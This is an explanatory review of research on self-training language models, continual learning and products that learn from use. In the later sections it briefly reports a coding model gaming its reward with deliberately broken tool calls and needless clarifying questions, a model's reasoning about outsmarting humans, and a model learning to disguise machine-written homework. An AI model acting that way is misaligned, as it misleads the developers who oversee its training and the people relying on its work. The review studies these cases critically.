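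High scores may partly reflect practice at this type of puzzle. The Decoder notes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller. It output the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this result is consistent with training on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Only the unfamiliar puzzles test whether a model can learn the rules by acting, because a model that guesses them before it acts has learned them from its training.

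### Free restarts and chosen worlds

Nearly all of these agents could fail without lasting consequences. Go-Explore reloads a saved game thousands of times, and the curious agents of 2018 restarted after dying in 128 parallel copies of a game. Physical experiments often can't be reset this way. A chemist can't return a flask to its state before a reaction, for example, and a robot that falls down the stairs isn't automatically put back at the top. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) studies agents that can't restart, though still in simulation. Its agent, MoReFree, goes back and forth between goals and starting positions, so it gathers more data near both. It also explored more of its surroundings than the earlier methods it was compared with, which gathered most of their data in a small part of the space.

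Restarts also hide the downsides of exploration. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an agent that tries everything will eventually make permanent mistakes, whereas a fatal jump in *Montezuma's Revenge* wastes only a few seconds. ARC-AGI-3 is more realistic in this respect because it penalizes every action, but the penalty is only a lower score, not physical damage such as a broken instrument.

The other difficulty is that people set up these worlds in ways that make them easier to explore. Designers of commercial games put interesting things where players will find them, and Hafner and colleagues rewarded their agent for intermediate steps toward obtaining a diamond. ARC Prize built its games from basic notions such as objects and counting, and confirmed that people could solve them all. An agent in such a world can count on having every control it needs and on there being rules it can discover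 in a reasonable number of moves, but nobody has arranged a cell culture or a power grid so that a newcomer can work it out.

ARC-AGI-3 is nevertheless a close analogue of the pendulum in the locked room in how it restricts input. The agent received a set of controls but no description of the rules or the goal, and it worked out both. In September it usually did so with fewer actions than a typical person. The agent therefore did not need a description when the rules were few and consistent and every action had an immediate, visible effect. Simulated games cannot show how much of that ability would remain if each action took a week, the results were noisy and the controls did not affect the variable that mattered.

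## Experiments with language models that train on data they generate

Exploring agents have mostly practised on games and puzzles that people designed. A language model can also write its own exercises, attempt them and train on the results, but higher scores alone do not show that it has learned anything new.

### A model that sets its own coding problems

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. People normally supply the problems and the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote the problems itself and a Python interpreter computed the answers.

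Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. The model sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Suppose the program removes duplicates from a list and sorts it, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. The model might face any of these tasks:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that produces the output [1, 3]. The list [1, 1, 3] is as good an answer as the original, because the interpreter checks it by running the program.
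- **Induction:** write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. The interpreter tests the answer on further pairs that the model has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, a round of training goes like this:

1. The model reads some of its earlier problems and proposes a different program with an input.
2. The interpreter runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, uses a package that could damage the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs.
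3. The model attempts the problem several times, and the interpreter marks each attempt.
4. The model receives one reward for solving problems and another for proposing suitable ones. Training adjusts the same weights for both roles.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing a problem is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the success rate s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. The reward is 0.875 for one success and 0.125 for seven. It is zero if all eight attempts fail, because the model then has no successful attempt to learn from, and also if all eight succeed, because the problem was too easy.

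The formula seems to favour problems that the model almost never solves, but those problems usually produce eight failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the average reward over eight attempts is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸,

which is highest when q is about 0.26. The model therefore does best by proposing problems that it currently solves about one time in four.

Zhao and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with seven billion parameters. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on mathematics tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. The gain in mathematics is surprising because the model had practised only on code. Models that other teams trained on human-selected coding problems gained an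 average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

When Zhao and colleagues trained a similar model to solve problems but didn't reward it for writing good ones, its overall average fell by only 1.4 points. When they stopped showing the model its earlier problems as examples, its mathematics average fell by about five points. They suggest that the examples made the new problems more varied.

The "zero" in the title refers to the problems used in this stage of training, but the model had already learned from a large body of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues also gave it one example to start from, a program that returns its input unchanged, though they say it could have started without one.

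### Voting instead of running the code

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the interpreter with a vote. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct, and training rewards the Solver for giving that answer.

If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

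1 − 2|a − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers match and 0.2 when nine do. The Solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven answers match, which removes the easiest questions and many that make no sense.

Voting works when the Solver's mistakes differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and the Solver makes ten attempts. If four attempts give 15 and the other six give six different numbers, the label is 15. If those six share a misreading and all give 12, the label is 12, and training on that label makes the misreading more common.

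Over three rounds, the average mathematics score of a model with four billion parameters rose from 42.6 to 49.1 per cent. But as the questions became harder, the accuracy of the labels, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79 to 63 per cent. After a fourth round, the model's average dropped to 46.5. Smaller models peaked earlier, the smallest after a single round, though all of them finished well above their starting scores.

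Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. In a second check, with another model as the judge, the smallest model began to decline when about 71 per cent of its labels were correct, while the largest kept improving until about 49 per cent of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models were also losing variety or amplifying their own biases.

Over a few rounds, voting can work at least as well as an interpreter. *UnifiedPlayers* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) reports average mathematics scores on two base models. R-Zero, which uses voting, scored 48.7 and 58.4 per cent, while Absolute Zero, which uses an interpreter, scored 46.4 and 56.0. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the verifier, however, because R-Zero trains on mathematics and Absolute Zero trains only on code.

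### Learning from what an action does

Many web and office tasks have neither a good verifier nor a short answer to vote on. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent can still learn from the results of its actions.

Zhang and colleagues' method starts with records of experts completing tasks. At each point in a record, the model proposes a few actions that the expert did not take, carries them out and saves the results. For example, a model that enters an invalid date while booking a flight receives an error message. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of training on these results.

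With *implicit world modelling*, the model first learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, then trains on the expert's actions in the usual way. The same weights predict states and choose actions, so the agent doesn't need a separate simulator.

With *self-reflection*, the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, then writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. If the model clicked on a $30 red shirt and the expert chose a $15 blue one, the explanation might be that the red shirt exceeded the customer's $20 budget. The model then trains to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

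Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with imitation learning, which uses only the experts' actions. They tested three models in eight environments, and both methods beat imitation in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates in per cent were:

| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science procedures (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
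| Trip planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Multi-step tool use (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tools from several domains (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Answering questions by search (SearchQA)* | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| General web tasks (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

*SearchQA uses a score for overlap with the correct answer.

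The best evidence that the consequences mattered comes from another comparison, in which Zhang and colleagues had the model explain the experts' actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. The model invented reasons that had no basis in the environment, and training on them cut the success rate in WebShop from 47.3 to 25.0 per cent, whereas self-reflection raised it to 58.2 per cent.

The method also reduced the need for human examples. In WebShop, agents trained this way with an eighth of the expert records outperformed agents trained by imitation learning on the full set. When Zhang and colleagues later added reinforcement learning in three environments that provide rewards, the agents that had learned from their own actions reached higher final scores.

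These agents explored only one step away from paths that experts had already found. Self-reflection treats the expert's choice as correct, so it could teach the model to defend an expert's mistake. The method also requires returning the agent to the same point to try several actions, but a real shop may not let it undo a purchase.

### Keeping only what frees storage

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) placed a model in networks of simulated Linux computers and instructed it to find and free storage space. They used no expert records or answers to match. The model had access to one computer and had to work out how to reach the others. It explored, listed strategies and wrote code to carry them out. If the code failed, it received the error message and could try again up to three times.

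The system kept an attempt for training only if the attempt gained usable space. After collecting 4,500 records, Dodgson and colleagues mixed in 500 older examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, fine-tuned the model and sent the new version back to gather more. They followed three lineages that all started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Up to version 5, every lineage trained on all its earlier data. After that, their training data differed:

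| Lineage | Training data from version 6 on | Space freed, version 1 | Version 5 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terese | All earlier rounds | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Miri | The three latest rounds | 3.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | Three best earlier rounds | 4.3% | 8.9% | 5.7% |

Dodgson and colleagues conclude that Miri's method can sustain improvement with limited memory, while Katalin's selection of peak results led to a collapse. The experiment can't establish this, because it followed only one lineage per method. At version 5, Terese was already freeing twice as much space as Miri, although both had followed the same method until then. Chance differences between lineages could therefore be as large as the differences that Dodgson and colleagues attribute to the training data.

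The later models also wrote code that nearly always failed at first, although they usually got some version to run. Dodgson and colleagues interpret this as learned exploration, in which the models failed deliberately to get informative error messages. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to reproduce failures in their training data. Every step of a successful attempt received equal credit, including the failed ones, and an attempt that needed corrections produced more training records than one that worked immediately. The models would then have learned to start with failing code even if the error messages were useless to them. Repeating the training without the failed steps could distinguish the two explanations.

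People also supplied more than the paper's title implies. They chose storage as the measure and stated the goal in the model's instructions. Freed space is an imperfect measure of survival. A network restarted when the model had taken all the space it could or had made the system unusable, whereas in a real computer such damage might remove whatever the agent needed to survive.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

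Dodgson and colleagues found that their models invented some strategies but merged or abandoned many more. This suggests that training mainly made the models rely on methods they already had.

Researchers try to distinguish new abilities from more reliable ones with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q,

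pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

When researchers have recorded n attempts, of which c were correct, they usually estimate it as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Two successes in eight give a pass@1 of 25 per cent and a pass@4 of about 79 per cent.

Training can make a model much more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might have a 5 per cent chance of solving any problem in a test on each attempt. After training, it might always solve 60 per cent of the problems and never solve the rest. Its pass@1 would rise from 5 to 60 per cent. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model would solve more than 99 per cent of them, while the trained model would still solve 60 per cent.

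Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. The base models already assigned a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models produced. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, however, could extend the range of problems it can solve.

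Results at high values of k need careful interpretation because lucky guesses count as successes. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63 per cent chance of finding the answer within 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues reduced this problem by inspecting the reasoning behind some answers and including coding tests, which are harder to pass by luck.

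Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that models in earlier experiments had been trained too briefly and on too few kinds of task. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and following instructions. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed on every attempt. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the base model had been weak, and grew little or not at all on some mathematics tests. The problems came with verifiers and the model did not write them, so the result supports long, varied training in general more than it supports training on self-set problems.

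The main results for self-set problems fit either explanation, because they measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Zhao and colleagues scored one answer per problem for Absolute Zero, and Huang and colleagues scored either one answer or the average of 32 for R-Zero. However, a large gain in mathematics from practice on code suggests that the model was getting better at using mathematics it had already learned. Huang and colleagues note that other researchers have tried using random rewards to train models to reason. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so if scores rise, the training must have brought out something the model could already do.

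Results from 2026 do not settle the question. Dodgson and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With four attempts at each problem, the base model solved 140, while the final versions of the three lineages solved between 131 and 135. Their single-attempt scores were also slightly lower. Chance could explain part of these small losses, and the models had been practising a different task. Still, the results show no sign that 12 rounds of training on their own successes widened the models' general programming ability.

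Problems that a model sets itself can extend what it can do in practice. Suppose a problem requires two techniques, and the model gets each right only 1 per cent of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 1 in 10,000, and it would need about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Practice on this problem is almost useless, because eight attempts will nearly always all fail. But if the model first practises problems that need only one of the techniques and learns to get each right half the time, its chance on the combined problem rises to 25 per cent, which is almost exactly the difficulty that Absolute Zero's reward favours.

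A language model assigns at least some probability to almost any string of text, so even before further training it could, strictly speaking, solve nearly any problem given unlimited attempts. Whether training has given the model a new ability or made an existing one more reliable therefore depends on how many attempts count as practical. A designer who wants to know whether a model lacks knowledge of a subject should give it many attempts, because a model that fails once may become competent after practising with a verifier.

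### Training on output that nobody corrects

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality that occurs when successive models train on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate new text, and trained the next model on that text, repeating the process over several generations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

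Rare material disappears first when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a fact appears in one out of 1,000 sentences that a model generates, and the next model trains on a random sample of 1,000 of those sentences. There is about a 37 per cent chance that the sample will not contain the fact. A model that learned only from that sample could not pass the fact on, so later generations would not recover it.

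Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that such experiments throw away the old data at every step. On the internet, machine-written text accumulates alongside human text. They analysed a simple case, fitting a linear formula to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is at most the original error multiplied by

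1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Each new batch of mistakes matters less because it makes up a smaller share of the total. They also trained models of text, molecules and images, and found that accumulation prevented collapse there too.

Accumulating data keeps the errors bounded but doesn't correct them. Even in the favourable case, the later models in the linear example are no better than the first. To improve on its original data, a model needs a way to distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

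R-Zero has only the Solver's own votes for this purpose, and it builds a new set of questions in every round without keeping the old ones. Its decline therefore resembles model collapse, although Huang and colleagues have not shown that the cause is the same. One remedy is to add some human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, a version of R-Zero that gives the Challenger human-written examples and trains the Solver on both human-written and generated problems of medium difficulty.

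The storage experiment shows that selection by an environment may also not be enough. Katalin trained only on attempts that had worked, with some human text mixed in, and still got worse. It could learn from this data which strategies had freed space in earlier networks, but not whether combining them would work in the next one.

### What the verifier contributes

A verifier can turn a model's guesses into a training signal that the model's own judgements of them could not provide. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information on average. This falls to about 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent, which is another reason to train on problems of intermediate difficulty.

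People decide what those bits are about. They may write no training examples at all and still determine, through the verifier, which behaviors training will strengthen:

| Method | What selects or corrects an attempt | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A Python interpreter | The language, the three kinds of task and the rules for valid programs |
| Huang and colleagues | Agreement among ten answers | The choice of mathematics, the voting rule and the limits on difficulty |
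| Zhang and colleagues | The state that follows an action | The environment and the expert records |
| Dodgson and colleagues | A gain in storage | The simulated computers, the goal and the measure of success |

Some of these choices exclude whole classes of behavior. Absolute Zero rejects programs with random outputs because the interpreter can't reliably check answers about them. The model gets no direct practice in predicting random processes, although Zhao and colleagues consider such programs important for future versions.

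A verifier also doesn't penalize problems it doesn't measure. When Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama model, one of its chains of reasoning described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The interpreter checks only the answer, so a passage like this doesn't reduce the reward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

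Liao and colleagues tried to train the verifier as well. One model plans tasks, another solves them with Python, and a third writes programs that check the solutions. A fixed procedure creates damaged copies of each solution, and the third model earns a reward when its checks accept the original and reject the copies. With Qwen3-4B, the average mathematics score reached 56.4 per cent, compared with 52.7 per cent for the strongest earlier method tested.

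The designers no longer write each check, but they still use their own knowledge to write the procedure that damages solutions. The checks detected 84.2 per cent of the damaged copies, which does not establish that they would catch mistakes the solver makes on its own. The verifier earns the same reward for accepting an original solution whether or not it is correct, so it could learn to approve a mistake that the solver often makes and the damaging procedure never imitates.

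*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search environment instead. One copy of a model writes questions that require several searches, and another learns to answer them. Neither trains on human-written questions or answers. Search can bring in facts that the designers may never have read. The information bound rules this out for a sealed Python interpreter. Readers can therefore infer little from a phrase like "without training data" about how much an agent could learn.

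Python can still cover a wide range of subjects. Suppose designers remove every document about codebreaking from a model's training data, then train the model as in Absolute Zero. The model could propose a program that scrambles a message. In the abduction task, it would then have to find a message that produces the scrambled text, which is the basic problem of codebreaking. The interpreter would grade each attempt accurately, even though nobody intended to teach the subject. Banning encryption packages would not prevent this, because a simple cipher takes only a few lines of ordinary code.

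To keep the model from learning codebreaking, the designers would have to restrict the programs it can propose as well as the documents it reads. The model can learn much less about chemistry from Python alone, because running code can check a calculation about a reaction but can't determine whether two liquids will react in a flask.

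## Studies of learning that continues after deployment

In the self-training experiments, developers used each round of data to update the model's weights. An agent working for a customer also produces data, such as error messages, test results and complaints, but this data has no lasting effect unless the agent saves it in a form it can use later.

### Three places to keep experience

Suppose the agent with the string and the clock has found that a 2.25 m pendulum takes 3.0 s to swing back and forth. It can keep this result in its context, in a stored memory or in its weights.

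The context is the text a model processes when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation and the output of its tools. It lasts until the session ends, unless it outgrows the available space and the harness has to cut or compress it. Whoever runs the harness can read it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the largest contexts at one to two million tokens (words or parts of words), and two million is about 25 novels.

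A stored memory is a file or database outside the model, which the agent rereads in later sessions. It lasts until someone deletes it, and anyone with access can inspect it. For example, Anthropic's assistant Claude seems to remember its users because it saves information from chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed.

Weights last until the developer replaces them, and they affect every session for everyone who uses that version. Nobody can read the pendulum result directly from the weights, so people can only check for it by questioning the model. Low-rank adaptation, a common compromise, keeps the model's existing weights fixed and adds a small set of trainable ones. Developers can't read the added weights either, but they can remove them.

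### Losing old skills and losing the ability to learn

Updating weights can fail in two ways. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills. The same weights serve many purposes, so training that makes a model better at chemistry may overwrite what it used for translation. *Loss of plasticity* is the loss of the ability to learn new things. A network with this problem might still translate well but improve less and less with each round of chemistry training.

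Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used a long series of simple tasks to study the second problem. Each task was to tell apart two of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was learning less well.

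The networks correctly classified up to 88 per cent of the test pictures on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The pattern held across 30 runs and many settings.

In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Its training continued to include the old kinds, so that forgetting would not be mistaken for loss of plasticity. At first, its earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds, the earlier training began to reduce its accuracy, which by the end was 5 per cent lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

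The effect was worst in an agent that gathered its own data. Dohare and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Even when the ground's friction stayed constant, the robot's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever activated.

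Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few of the least useful units while ordinary training goes on. Each unit has a utility u, which the algorithm updates at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|.

Here h is the unit's output and the w are the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3, while a dormant unit contributes nothing. The algorithm gives the unit with the lowest utility new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network can already do. The new unit starts with a utility of zero, so the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a while. In the test with 100 kinds of object, replacing about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity. With the algorithm,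 the robot with constant friction kept improving throughout the experiment.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that standard deep learning does not work when learning has to continue. Applying this conclusion to language models is an extrapolation. The researchers say that a systematic study of such models would have cost too much, and that plasticity loss may not appear at all over a small number of tasks. In a cheaper test with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones. The experiments also provide little evidence about forgetting, because the networks either kept practising the old material or were not tested on it again.

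### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source, and under reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model's own answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested both models on unrelated skills. With RL, the old skills hardly changed as the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused substantial forgetting.

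To find out why, they measured how far each update moved the model from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training and π(y) the probability afterwards, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y)),

averaged over questions from the new task. In one test, a small network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. Suppose it sees a 4. With invented numbers, two equally accurate outcomes might look like this:

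| Network | Answers "4" | Answers "8" | Answers "9" | KL divergence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After rewards for any even answer | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After training on the label "8" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both trained networks give an even answer 99 per cent of the time. But the rewards mostly made the network more likely to give an answer it already favoured, while the labels trained it to stop giving that answer.

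The KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the digit test, whichever method had produced the update, and 71 per cent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it penalises wrong answers. A version that only rewarded right answers preserved old skills about as well, and a method that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. So reinforcement learning forgot less because it trained on the model's own answers.

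Supervised fine-tuning can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if someone picks the labels well. Shenfeld and colleagues found this when they calculated which correct labels would change the small network least and trained it on them. They can't yet explain why a large shift on a new task damages old skills, and they did not test models as large as those that leading companies deploy.

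An agent that learns from its own attempts should therefore be able to keep learning longer without forgetting what it knew. As with problems an agent sets itself, though, rewards in any one round can only strengthen answers it already gives sometimes. To learn an answer it would never give, it needs outside information, such as a tool's output or a user's correction.

### Turning replies into training signal

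In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects such information while people use an agent. The system is named after OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on users' own computers, but the two projects are not directly connected, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. After each action, a second model reads what happened next and extracts up to two kinds of signal.

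The system trains the model on two signals. The first is a grade of +1, 0 or −1, decided by majority vote over several readings. A passing test earns +1, and a user who repeats the question is probably dissatisfied. The second is a hint, which the system extracts only if the reply contains a real correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The system adds the hint to the original request and has the same model recalculate the probability of each word in its earlier answer. If a word had a probability of 0.1 without the hint and 0.2 with it, the gap in log probability is ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69, and training makes the word more likely. Wang and colleagues cap the gap at 1 in this experiment because some hints change probabilities so much that training becomes unstable.

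The study tested the system on three simulated users, each played by a larger language model. A student wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users never stated these preferences in their opening message. The agent passed once its first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions.

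When the three users shared one model, it needed 10.3 sessions on average, while Mem0, a system that stores memories without changing the weights, needed 14.5. When each user had a separate model, the averages were nearly equal, at 15.0 and 15.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' wishes were related and that practice with one helped with the others.

This is modest evidence of learning in use, because no real users took part and the preferences concerned style that simple rules could check. For instance, a grading reply failed if it was shorter than 100 tokens. But in the student's case, the model learned to disguise its writing after repeated complaints that it was recognisable, which shows how control over the training signal can move from the developer to the user.

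### Keeping a playbook instead

Other researchers leave the model's weights unchanged and improve the text it reads. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had agents maintain a playbook of short entries, each with counters for how often it had helped or misled them. The same language model attempts a task as the Generator, extracts lessons from the attempt as the Reflector, and turns those lessons into new or revised entries as the Curator. An ordinary program then merges the entries into the playbook.

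Separate entries avoid the loss of information that can occur when a model rewrites all its notes at once. In one case, an agent was solving 66.7 per cent of its tasks with notes that had grown to 18,282 tokens. At the next rewrite, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and the success rate fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it achieved with no notes. Stored memory can therefore suffer a kind of catastrophic forgetting. With separate entries, the agent can add a lesson without changing the others. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 10.6 per cent over strong alternatives on agent tasks. The agents could learn from whether their code ran, without being given correct answers.

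A later comparison was less favourable. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave agents long series of related problems in six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, and scores higher if it makes fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the designers reorganise the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

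To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement.

The best result was close to that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 per cent with the simplest method, which keeps the whole history in the context. The same model gained 18.2 per cent with a notepad that it maintained itself. This comparison is the most informative because the model was the same, and it suggests that agents leave things they later need out of their notes. ACE came tenth with 8.6 per cent and cost more than any other system. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

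Newer memory methods may do better. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that a method that also revises the procedure for writing notes reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. But *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a large test based on office-style work with people, identifies continual learning as a key challenge for current harnesses.

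### What deployed products do

The best-documented product that updates its weights from use is Composer, the coding model in the programming tool Cursor. Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the new version. It releases that version if the tests find no significant regression.

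The gains are small, according to the company's own figures. In a comparison with real users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which the model learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Both habits came from real use, so inspecting the original training data could not have revealed them.

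Cursor's process resembles the central, tested updates that Drexler expected in 2019, but it is not yet typical of general assistants. Transformer reports that companies freeze a leading model's weights when they deploy it, so a user's praise for an answer doesn't change them. The article calls this fortunate, since hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could eventually make it forget its original training.

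Frequent retraining is becoming easier to buy, however. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory has opened a platform where customers can connect an open model to their own software and retrain the model on feedback from their work. Harvey, one of its customers, uses the platform to train models to analyze contracts. The founders stress that people stay in control of the training.

Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes an experimental method that Google researchers Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented on 27 October 2026. While "awake", the model holds new information in short-term components. During a scheduled "sleep", it takes no input, transfers that information into long-term weights reserved for it, and then trains on examples it generates. In a test, the model learned new languages one after another with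 almost no loss of the earlier ones. People define the training rules, and Google had not put the method into a product.

### Whether agents need to go on learning

Richard Sutton, a co-author of the plasticity study, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it must keep updating. They therefore call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but this is a prediction, because the published experiments tested plasticity rather than forgetting.

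The hypothesis is a good argument against relying on a fixed store of knowledge, but it doesn't show where the updates should be stored, because an agent that keeps up-to-date notes is also revising its approximation. The opposing view is that long contexts will be enough. If an employee needs six months to become useful, a model could perhaps hold six months of work in its context and never change its weights. Transformer quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that companies only need to "keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform society even if they never learned continually.

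In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that agents should learn from deployment by updating their weights rather than relying on long contexts. Current training works best where a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same task in identical simulations. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times, so an agent has to learn such work from a few real attempts. Patel adds that deployment reveals the most valuable information, such as what an organisation actually does and which mistakes the model makes there, and that companies waste this information if it never reaches the weights. He also argues that a context that grows with every user can't scale, and that compressing information into weights helps a learner to generalise.

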